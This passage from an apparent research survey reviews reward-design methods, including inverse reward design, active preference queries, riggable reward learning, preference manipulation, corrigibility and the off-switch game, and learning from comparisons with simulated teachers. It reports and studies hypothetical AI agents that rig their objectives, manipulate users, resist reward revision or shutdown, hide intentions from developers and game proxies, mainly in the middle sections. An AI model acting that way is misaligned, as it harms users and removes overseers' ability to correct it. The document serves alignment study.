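This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose it considers +10 and −10 equally likely as the reward for a lava cell, and crossing one would save three steps that each lose 1 point. The average reward for lava is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut for an expected gain of 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many possible sets of weights and plan for the worst of them. In the worst case here, crossing the lava gives a net loss of 7, so the robot goes around. They point out that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

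They tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. The other version imitated reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched during training but differed on lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In both, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally.

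A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell and no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the proxy was a weighted sum of those measurements. It did much worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that could label cells only as dirt, grass or target, because the program had to find a weighted sum of raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned on those labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated the proxies themselves, at random in the simplest versions. The tests therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not that the formula describes real designers.

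The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. To evaluate a proxy, the program has to compare it with the others the designer could have written, and it has to solve a planning problem for each of those.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, without worrying whether it works in the others, and the program infers a single true objective from all the rewards.

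### Choosing between reward functions

A finished reward function shows what the designer considers best in training, but little about how they rank everything else. In the full flight example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and her agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 non-stop flight she wanted, and she considers the reward function finished. She never notices that she left out overnight flights. Inverse reward design would correctly treat her preference about them as unknown, but would have no way to learn it.

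In active inverse reward design, the program shows Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. In the example, it offers two, both of which ignore stops. One would lead the program to buy the $6 overnight flight, and the other the $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice between them shows how she feels about flying overnight. After each answer, the program updates its beliefs with the formula from inverse reward design and uses expected information gain to choose the next question.

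A designer can reveal much more by comparing inferior options as well than by only naming the best one. If an error-free designer picks a favourite from five candidate reward functions, there are five possible answers, but enough pairwise choices could reveal any of 120 rankings.

Mindermann and colleagues also designed feature questions, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps by moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. The designer can then choose among many reward functions without seeing them all listed.

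The tests used simulated designers. One task was to choose among 100 flights described by 20 features, and the other was to navigate a grid towards hot objects and away from cold ones. Each experiment used one training environment and up to 20 questions, then measured regret in 100 new environments. Large sets of reward functions gave better results on the first question, but small sets overtook full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing questions by information gain worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

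All of these questions concern one training environment, so the answers can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in it. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore asks each question in a batch of environments. In a simulated test with ten environments per batch, one question identified the true reward, but it took ten answers because the simulated designer answered separately for each environment. When Liampas asked for one overall answer per batch, the program never settled on a reward function.

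Liampas also introduced new features in later batches, and the program learned their weights quickly. This simulates a robot encountering lava for the first time, except that the program already had an empty slot for each new feature. A real designer would have to notice that a feature was missing and add it.

### Proposing environments where the reward may fail

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program chooses the environment and the designer writes the reward. In the paper's driving simulation, a car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars.

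The designer starts by writing a reward that works in an initial scene. The program uses the formula from inverse reward design to treat this reward as evidence about the true objective, and represents the probability distribution over possible objectives with 500 sampled sets of weights. It then draws 64 candidate scenes and estimates how much information the designer's next reward would provide in each. It proposes the most informative scene, the designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. Each proposal took about four minutes to compute.

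The program favours scenes where the plausible reward functions lead to different driving, because a new reward for a scene where they all led to the same driving would reveal nothing. The current reward often fails in the scenes it picks. One such scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, which a designer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped.

He and Dragan first ran nine rounds with simulated designers, comparing their method with picking scenes at random and with picking the most crowded ones. Their method produced lower regret in new scenes than either alternative. The inferred objective also did better than the designer's latest reward taken literally, so the inference helped as well as the choice of scenes.

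Then they asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and completed four rounds with each way of choosing scenes. Nobody knew the true objective, so He and Dragan tested the rewards in new scenes and counted violations of seven rules, including rules against colliding, leaving the road, speeding and accelerating uncomfortably hard. Rewards designed with the informative scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

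The experts also rated how well the car behaved in each proposed scene under the reward they had just written. The car behaved worse in the informative scenes than in the crowded ones. In several of the scenes they rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules but, for example, narrowly avoided a crash. An automatic search for rule violations would have missed these scenes.

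This study is some of the more direct evidence that interaction can improve a reward function, because the designers were people and spent the same number of rounds on each method. But it was small, used a simplified task, and compared ways of choosing scenes rather than comparing revision with careful preparation. All of the revision took place before deployment, so the study supports an interactive process that could replace some later revision by exposing failures earlier. That works only if the simulator contains the situations that will cause trouble. He and Dragan warn that the car could fail in unanticipated ways if real conditions were very different.

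### Comparing trajectories

People can compare examples of behaviour instead of writing or choosing reward functions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate pairs of driving trajectories and ask people which was better. The program started with a range of possible reward weights and chose each question to remove as much of that range as possible, a criterion called volume removal. In simulated driving, this method learned the reward faster than asking random questions or choosing from a ready-made list of trajectories. They also proved a limit on the number of questions it needs.

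Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, identified a flaw in volume removal by proving that questions with identical options always maximize its score. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. The flight question, with answer probabilities of 43% and 57%, scores 0.49. A choice between two identical flights, with probabilities of 50% each, would score 0.50, the highest possible score for a question with two options. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on other, more useful questions.

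Even when the options differ, they may be too close to tell apart. If a robot's best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. A person's answer would halve the range, but few people could answer reliably.

Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person. A question with identical options scores 0.98 bits or more for unpredictability but loses all of it, because the answer would be just as unpredictable if the objective were known. The best questions have answers that the program can't predict but the person can give confidently. In simulations of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that the program learned the reward faster with information gain than with volume removal, and participants in a small user study found the information-gain questions easier.

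Bıyık and colleagues also proved that the program should stop asking questions when the burden of even the best available one outweighs its value. The designer has to express this burden, such as the person's time, in bits. If the burden of asking about flights is 0.2 bits, the 0.30-bit question is worth asking, but at 0.4 bits it is not.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that choosing questions by information gain still wastes some of them on pinning down every weight, even when different weights lead to the same behaviour. For example, a buyer who would pay $2.50 to avoid an overnight flight and one who would pay $3 both choose the $8 daytime flight. Ellis and colleagues instead choose questions that separate reward functions only if they differ in a way that matters, such as how they rank behaviours.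 This worked better than ordinary information gain in their experiments, which included a robotics task and a language task with real data. However, the designer has to decide which differences matter, because the same two buyers will choose differently if the next daytime flight costs $2.70 more than the overnight one.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines comparisons with demonstrations. The program first uses the demonstrations to form a rough estimate of the objective, then starts choosing which comparisons to ask for.

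### From objectives to features to weights

Most of these methods start from a list of features that someone has already chosen. Shi and Knox's 2026 framework also covers choosing the features. The designer first finds measurable variables for the objectives, then decides which ones to include in the reward.

The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if all of its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the set of variables that is easiest to measure and covers everything the designer wants. For example, if route length and speed determine the duration of a trip, the reward could include either duration or both of its causes, whichever is easier to measure.

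That substitution can go wrong. In Pan and colleagues' traffic example, average speed is one cause of commuting time, and rewarding it alone led to the blocked ramp. The coverage rule would prevent this only if the diagram included every other cause. Even then, the reward would not equal commuting time, because Shi and Knox use a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of length and speed equals length divided by speed.

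The procedure treats every possible set of weights as a point in space, and each "would you rather" answer rules out the points on one side of a plane. The program chooses questions that cut through the middle of the remaining region, so it needs on the order of n log κ answers for n variables, where κ grows with n and with the precision required. With five variables, a starting range of 1 and an error tolerance of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the actual number of answers could be several times higher or lower.

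The program chooses its questions so that every cut leaves some possible weights on both sides. Either answer is therefore consistent with all the earlier ones, which Shi and Knox present as an advantage. But if someone answers carelessly, the procedure discards the true weights and gives no sign of a problem. Asking an occasional question twice could reveal this, though it would take more of the person's time. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how often such errors would happen.

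### When the assumptions are wrong

Suppose the flight buyer keeps choosing the daytime flight because it leaves from a nearer airport. If the program has no feature for airports, it will attribute each choice to a dislike of flying overnight. One choice raises the probability of the $3 hypothesis to 86%, and three raise it above 99%, so more questions of the same kind make the program assign a higher probability to the wrong explanation.

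Mindermann and colleagues produced a similar failure in simulation. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of their program assumed a simple weighted sum. Its uncertainty about the reward fell almost to zero, yet it still performed badly in new environments. A version that could represent combinations learned the reward well, even though the questions used only simple weighted sums. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible statistical model. This flexibility helps when the program combines the right features in the wrong way, but it can't add a missing feature such as the airport.

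The program's model of the person may also be wrong. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, notes that most research on choosing questions relies on the same simple model, in which people choose options with higher returns more often. If the program assumes a β of 2 when the buyer's is 0.5, a single daytime choice raises its confidence in the $3 hypothesis to 98% instead of the correct 70%.

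Some errors of this kind may be tolerable. He and Dragan's program used a β of 1, while their simulated designers had a β of 0.1 or less, and the method still beat the alternatives. But those designers made random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. Errors don't tend to cancel out when a designer always forgets the same consideration, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic mistakes to future work. Studies of real designers are a better guide to how common these mistakes are.

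Finally, all of these methods are designed to find a single true objective that stays fixed throughout the questioning. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a doctoral thesis on learning from several kinds of feedback, states explicitly that its way of combining demonstrations and comparisons works as long as the reward function is "stationary and unimodal". This means that the function doesn't change and, roughly, that the answers reflect one set of preferences instead of a mixture.

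People who are still making up their minds don't meet this condition. Liampas observes that a real person answering the questions doesn't know the true reward function either. In their user study, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features before the questions began, to encourage them to be consistent. That makes the answers easier to interpret, but it also means participants did some of their deciding before the program started to learn.

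A change of mind causes a different problem. Suppose the buyer chooses the daytime flight three times, then stops minding overnight flights and chooses the cheaper one every time. The program at first treats the new choices as mistakes, and it doesn't rate the $0 hypothesis as more likely until after the fifth. If it had followed the stopping rule, it might not have asked again, because the proof behind that rule assumes that questions never become more valuable later. Giving old answers less weight would shorten the delay, but it would also discard good evidence about buyers whose wishes hadn't changed.

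## Formal arguments about agents that can influence their own objective

Methods that learn an objective by asking questions assume that an answer reveals the objective without changing it. That assumption can fail when an agent acts while people are still revising its reward. Its actions may affect what people tell it, which determines how those actions will be scored. The agent can then score higher either by performing well or by steering people towards a reward that is easier to earn.

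In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) see value in involving people during training, because people can correct the reward when the agent finds an exploit. But if the agent learns its reward while maximising it, it has an incentive to influence the feedback.

### Choosing which supervisor to ask

Suppose a warehouse robot can load a lorry or mend a shelf. The loading reward gives 10 for loading and nothing for mending. The shelf reward gives 2 for mending and nothing for loading. The robot adopts the reward named by the first supervisor it asks. It already knows that Ana will name the loading reward and Ben the shelf reward.

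Asking Ana leads to a score of 10 and asking Ben to a score of 2, so the robot asks Ana. It learns nothing from her answer and has chosen its own objective by choosing whom to ask.

Now suppose that Ana's office is far away and the walk costs 3 points under either reward. The robot still goes to Ana, because 7 is more than 2. It could have asked Ben, who is nearby, and loaded the lorry anyway. That would have scored 10 under the loading reward and 0 under the shelf reward, whereas going to Ana scores 7 and −3, so the robot gives up 3 points whichever reward is right. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

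The robot may also avoid asking. Suppose both supervisors would name the shelf reward, but the robot gives each reward half the weight until it asks. Loading the lorry without asking scores 5 on average, while asking and then mending the shelf scores 2. So the robot loads the lorry, even though it can predict that both supervisors would tell it not to.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

In the formal version, a learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete record h of the agent's actions and observations. The average reward function that a policy leads to is:

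average reward function = Σₕ P(h | policy) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The process is unriggable if, from every point onwards, this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. The warehouse process is riggable, because one policy leads to the loading reward and another to the shelf reward.

A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely helps it work out which environment it is in:

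P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment. If the robot doesn't know what a customer ordered, and Ana and Ben both relay that customer's order, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either supervisor reveals the order but cannot change it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose Ana and Ben are each equally likely to name either job, independently of each other. The robot then has a 50% chance of getting each reward, whoever it asks. But when they disagree, its choice of supervisor still determines the objective.

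In an example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins instead. There is still a 50% chance that the agent is rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance that it is rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the rewards anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

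Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable reward-learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If the process is riggable, its reward functions can always be reassigned so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour. This is only limited reassurance, because the counterpart can infer an objective that neither supervisor asked for. When the supervisors answer independently, for example, their agreement on loading counts in one such counterpart as evidence that the true objective is 1.5 times the loading reward minus half the shelf reward.

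### Asking what people would have said

The proposed fix is to define the objective by what people would have said if the agent had followed some default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own reward. It can't do this if it is told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago, or the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the last case, the agent can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

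They tested the repair on a small grid where a simulated agent could ask its mother or father whether to be a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step lowered its score by 0.1. The repaired agent's objective was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, and in the scores below, her answer counts as correct.

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Its score | Repaired agent's score |
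|---|---|---|---|
| Mother is certain to say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then goes back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both are certain to say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The repair works here because the experimenters chose the right default and the agent could learn what the mother would say. But the repair has a serious drawback for ongoing revision. If the default is that nobody switched the agent on, nobody would have seen what it did, so corrections prompted by its behaviour don't count towards its objective.

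Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, people must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. The results therefore give some support to carefully preparing both the reward and the rule for revising it. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" compromise could be easier to specify and modify.

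### When the agent changes the person

An agent may influence what people want as well as what they say. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving the person a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, and the reward function R_θ depends on θ. The same event can therefore be good by the person's old preferences and bad by their new ones. If no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the model alone does not determine what the agent should do.

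In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

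Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Standard | What the agent maximises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's reward by the preferences held at that moment | Favours making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final | Everything by the preferences held at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so one step is enough to justify converting Bob |
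| Initial | Everything by the preferences held at the start | Can lock people in, or push Derek into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts | Reward by the preferences people would have had without the AI | Rules out help in improving on those preferences, and still fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The next step's reward only | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
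| Privileged | Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Only policies at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of preferences | Often leaves only inaction |

The last standard, one of their own proposals, also rules out any policy if another permitted policy is better by some preferences and no worse by the rest.

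Current methods implicitly use some of these standards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time standard. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the initial standard. Asking raters to judge a language model's finished answers resembles the final standard, which might help explain why some models flatter people.

Updating the reward model regularly may not help. Once a system has persuaded Bob to believe conspiracy theories, his new feedback will show that he wants more of them. The updated objective will match his current preferences, but only because the system changed them.

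Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and a change between them is permanent. They prove that an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if it would raise the average real-time reward in the long run. For instance, a change that loses 500 points once and then gains 1 point a day makes up the loss after 500 days. Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive, but it also keeps the agent from accounting for the user trust that clickbait loses over time.

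These examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often. They also show that better information about people would not solve the problem, because the agent in them already knows every reward function and how it changes. With the same numbers but a different story, the influence can even seem welcome, as it might to a child who hates piano lessons at first and is later glad of them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

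### The incentive to resist revision

An agent that cannot change what people want may still have a reason to stop them changing its reward function. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 for finishing its task, but there is a 50% chance that someone will rewrite its reward function first, after which it will do something worth nothing under the current one. Judged by the current function, its expected reward is 5 if it leaves the person free to intervene and 10 if it prevents the revision. The agent gains by resisting if doing so reduces its reward by less than 5, even if the new reward function would be much better for people.

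In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even when it has an incentive to resist. They study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass this behaviour on to any new systems it builds. Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all these conditions.

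One approach is to compensate the agent for what it loses when someone presses the shutdown button. If continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth nothing, the agent receives 10 when it shuts down, so it gains nothing by interfering. But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to put effort into keeping it working. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, therefore lists wanting to preserve the button as one of the requirements.

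### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

A different approach is to make the agent uncertain about its objective, so that a correction gives it useful information. Assistance games use this idea. A person and a robot share an objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this to shutdown. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Acting immediately is worth 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the plan's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 6. In general, if U is the value of the plan:

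E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad. Under these assumptions, the robot gains by leaving the switch alone.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2q, so it is better than acting immediately only if q is below about 35%. If the robot has learned more and is 95% confident that the plan is good, the limit falls to about 4%. At 100% confidence, any chance of error makes acting immediately better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but that with a less rational person, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. As the example shows, uncertainty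 may not be enough.

A robot may need to disobey some orders to be useful. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) considers a person who knows the objective but sometimes gives poor orders. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot can do better than this person's orders only by sometimes departing from them.

The argument also depends on the robot having a suitable model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the basic form of an assistance game.) Hadfield-Menell's simulation of orders showed that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about can keep overriding orders it should follow. An order to stop may be one of them.

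Even with the right model of the objective, the robot can misread the person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) points out that an irrational person may systematically act against their own interests, which leads the agent to infer the wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell found that a person can teach a robot very efficiently by using actions purely as signals, but that the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets those signals differently than the person intended.

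Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that deference based on uncertainty does not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about that, but not about whether to make paperclips. Once it has learned all it thinks people can teach it, it no longer has a reason to consult them at all.

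A defender of assistance games can reply that a robot with a sound model would by then know what people want, leaving little to correct. This is a good reply if the model includes the true objective and interprets people correctly. But people want to be able to correct a system largely in case they got one of those wrong.

The basic off-switch game assumes that the person knows what they want and that the robot cannot change it. If the robot can persuade the person before they decide, its reason to wait for their decision no longer protects them from the kind of influence Carroll and colleagues describe.

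### Correcting rewards as problems appear

In practice, people might not need an agent that always accepts correction if they can correct its reward early enough. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward for the agent to optimise. The user would report how satisfied they were, and the network would use that feedback to adjust the combination.

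Silver and Sutton's strongest argument is that the first reward doesn't have to be right. If an agent told to make paperclips started to cause concern, people's reactions could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People already set goals for one another and adjust them when someone games the system. A fixed system couldn't be corrected this way, and could also become unsuited to a changing world. A small amount of feedback could guide a great deal of learning. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

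Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that trial-and-error correction works today and will keep working for some time. But he argues that a sufficiently good planner will treat the chance that developers switch it off or change its reward as one more obstacle. It might hide its intentions until it can no longer be stopped. Developers might also train away the early warning signs and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

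Byrnes also argues that adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach their tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for positive feedback could force the user to give it. Because an agent judges a new plan by its learned estimate of the reward, feedback may correct a bad estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere.

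The danger depends partly on what the agent optimises. An agent that maximises only its current reward has a reason to resist an update, while one that maximises user feedback has a reason to manipulate the user. Silver and Sutton allow for both interpretations and do not explain how to prevent either problem. Byrnes supports his claim that all the available rewards are dangerous with examples and a challenge to propose a better one, not a proof. His examples also assume an agent that optimises very thoroughly, whereas Marklund and colleagues showed that optimising a poor proxy only weakly can still be beneficial.

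Shortening the agent's planning horizon might reduce the incentive to take control, but Byrnes notes that this would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. One commenter on his post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build highly capable systems. Another expects developers' fixes to work in every case they test but fail in more extreme ones.

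An older argument explains why fixes might keep failing. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers an agent whose best option is some bad behaviour X. If people add a penalty for X, the agent may switch to the most similar behaviour that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that X probably scored highly on the agent's reward, and that the replacement may be just as dangerous.

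Suppose an agent tries to maximize the step count on a tracker, which records 100,000 steps on a paint shaker, 90,000 on a washing machine, 30,000 on a dog's collar and 8,000 when the user goes for a walk. The walk becomes the best option only after people ban the first three. If there are no other tricks, those bans solve the problem. But a more capable agent may find others, which is why *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the problem will return whenever more strategies become available.

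People could do better by treating each patch as evidence, as inverse reward design does with a reward function. For example, three bans on attaching the tracker to something else would suggest that users have to take the steps themselves. *Nearest unblocked strategy* questions whether people could supply enough examples to convey everything they mean. The examples would also come only from failures that people notice, so if the agent faked a walk convincingly, nobody would know to ban it.

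## Experiments with simulated teachers

Byrnes accepts that correcting rewards by trial and error works today. Much of the experimental evidence for this comes from training runs in which simulated teachers that know the true reward answered the questions instead of people. Most tests of inverse reward design likewise used simulated designers.

Researchers use simulated teachers because people would be too slow. Comparing five methods on six tasks, with ten runs per method on each task and 1,400 comparisons per run, would require 420,000 answers. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 470 hours. A simulated teacher also lets researchers score the agent exactly, using the reward function they hid from it.

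Unlike a simulated teacher, a person may not have a complete objective before the first question, and may find it harder to compare two runs of several thousand steps than two runs of ten.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most later work follows a design that Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and which developers later adapted to train language models. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the score from them. Three processes run side by side:

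1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's runs. A teacher picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

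The refitted model changes what the agent tries next, which produces new clips to compare.

The program chooses which pairs to show the teacher by training several reward models on different random samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This is a crude substitute for calculating information gain, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, the formula also includes a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, so the predicted probability of an answer never rises above 95%.

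Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human teachers and, separately, with a program that always picked the clip with the higher score. Contractors did most of the human teaching after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. One of the researchers taught two of the robot tasks because time was short. People made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

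The human answers worked nearly as well as the program's. On most robot tasks, they were between half as efficient and equally efficient. On most games, they did about as well or slightly worse. The agent with human teachers never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. These comparisons are rough, since each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three or five runs.

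People did better than the program on two tasks. For the simulated robot Ant, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, they favoured any progress towards passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by chance. In both cases people gave hints about how to succeed, which a program that only adds up the score can't give.

With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Treating means as ends in this way seems to have helped here, although Marklund and colleagues showed that it can be disastrous.

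In one experiment with a simulated teacher, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it, keeping the total the same. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

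This is good evidence that a reward model needs judgements about what the current policy does. It is weaker evidence against carefully preparing a dataset in advance, because the early comparisons came from agents that could barely play, and a prepared dataset could have included skilled play from other sources. The teacher's objective also stayed the same throughout, so the later comparisons corrected the reward model's errors about that objective rather than updating it to a new one.

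### Keeping old experience up to date

Each time the reward model changes, some of what the agent has learned becomes obsolete. Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by using algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, but these need a great deal of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses an algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Each stored step includes the reward the agent received, which may come from an outdated version of the reward model.

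PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave a car 2 points for each step it blocked the ramp, and the current one gives it −1. Without recalculation, the agent would keep learning from the old scores. Recalculating takes no human effort, and it considerably improved performance in a test with a four-legged robot and 1,400 simulated comparisons.

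PEBBLE updates the rewards assigned to old experience, but it keeps the teacher's old comparisons and fits the reward model to all of them. This suits only a teacher whose preferences never change.

Before the first question, the agent also explores for a while, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A new agent moves almost at random, so a teacher has little basis for preferring one of its clips over another. With both techniques and 1,400 comparisons, agents on the walking and running tasks did as well as agents trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with at least as many comparisons.

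Lee and colleagues also taught some agents themselves, spending no more than an hour on each. They used 50 comparisons to teach a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. In a test with a two-legged walking robot, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward function earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 human comparisons to train an agent to walk on both.

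That result exposes a weakness of simulated teachers. In the main experiments, the simulated teacher judged behavior by the benchmark's reward function, which did not penalize walking on one leg. These experiments can show whether an agent has learned a given reward function, but not whether that function describes the task well.

### Teachers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought that testing only with a teacher that is always right was unrealistic, so they built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with six simulated teachers. One is always right, and each of the other five differs from it in one way. The table shows how each teacher judges an invented pair of ten-step clips. Clip A earns 5 points on its first step and nothing afterwards, while clip B earns 4 points on its last step and nothing before. The two thresholds are also invented.

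| Teacher | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher return | A |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 | A, with a probability of 73% |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | A, with a probability of 90% |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below 6 | None |
| Tie-calling | Calls the clips equal if their returns differ by less than 2 | Equal |
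| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end | B, because A's 5 points count as only 1.9 |

PEBBLE and the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tie-calling teachers. On the hardest task, walking on four legs, the skipping and tie-calling teachers led to better results than the perfect one. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, which can give wrong answers.

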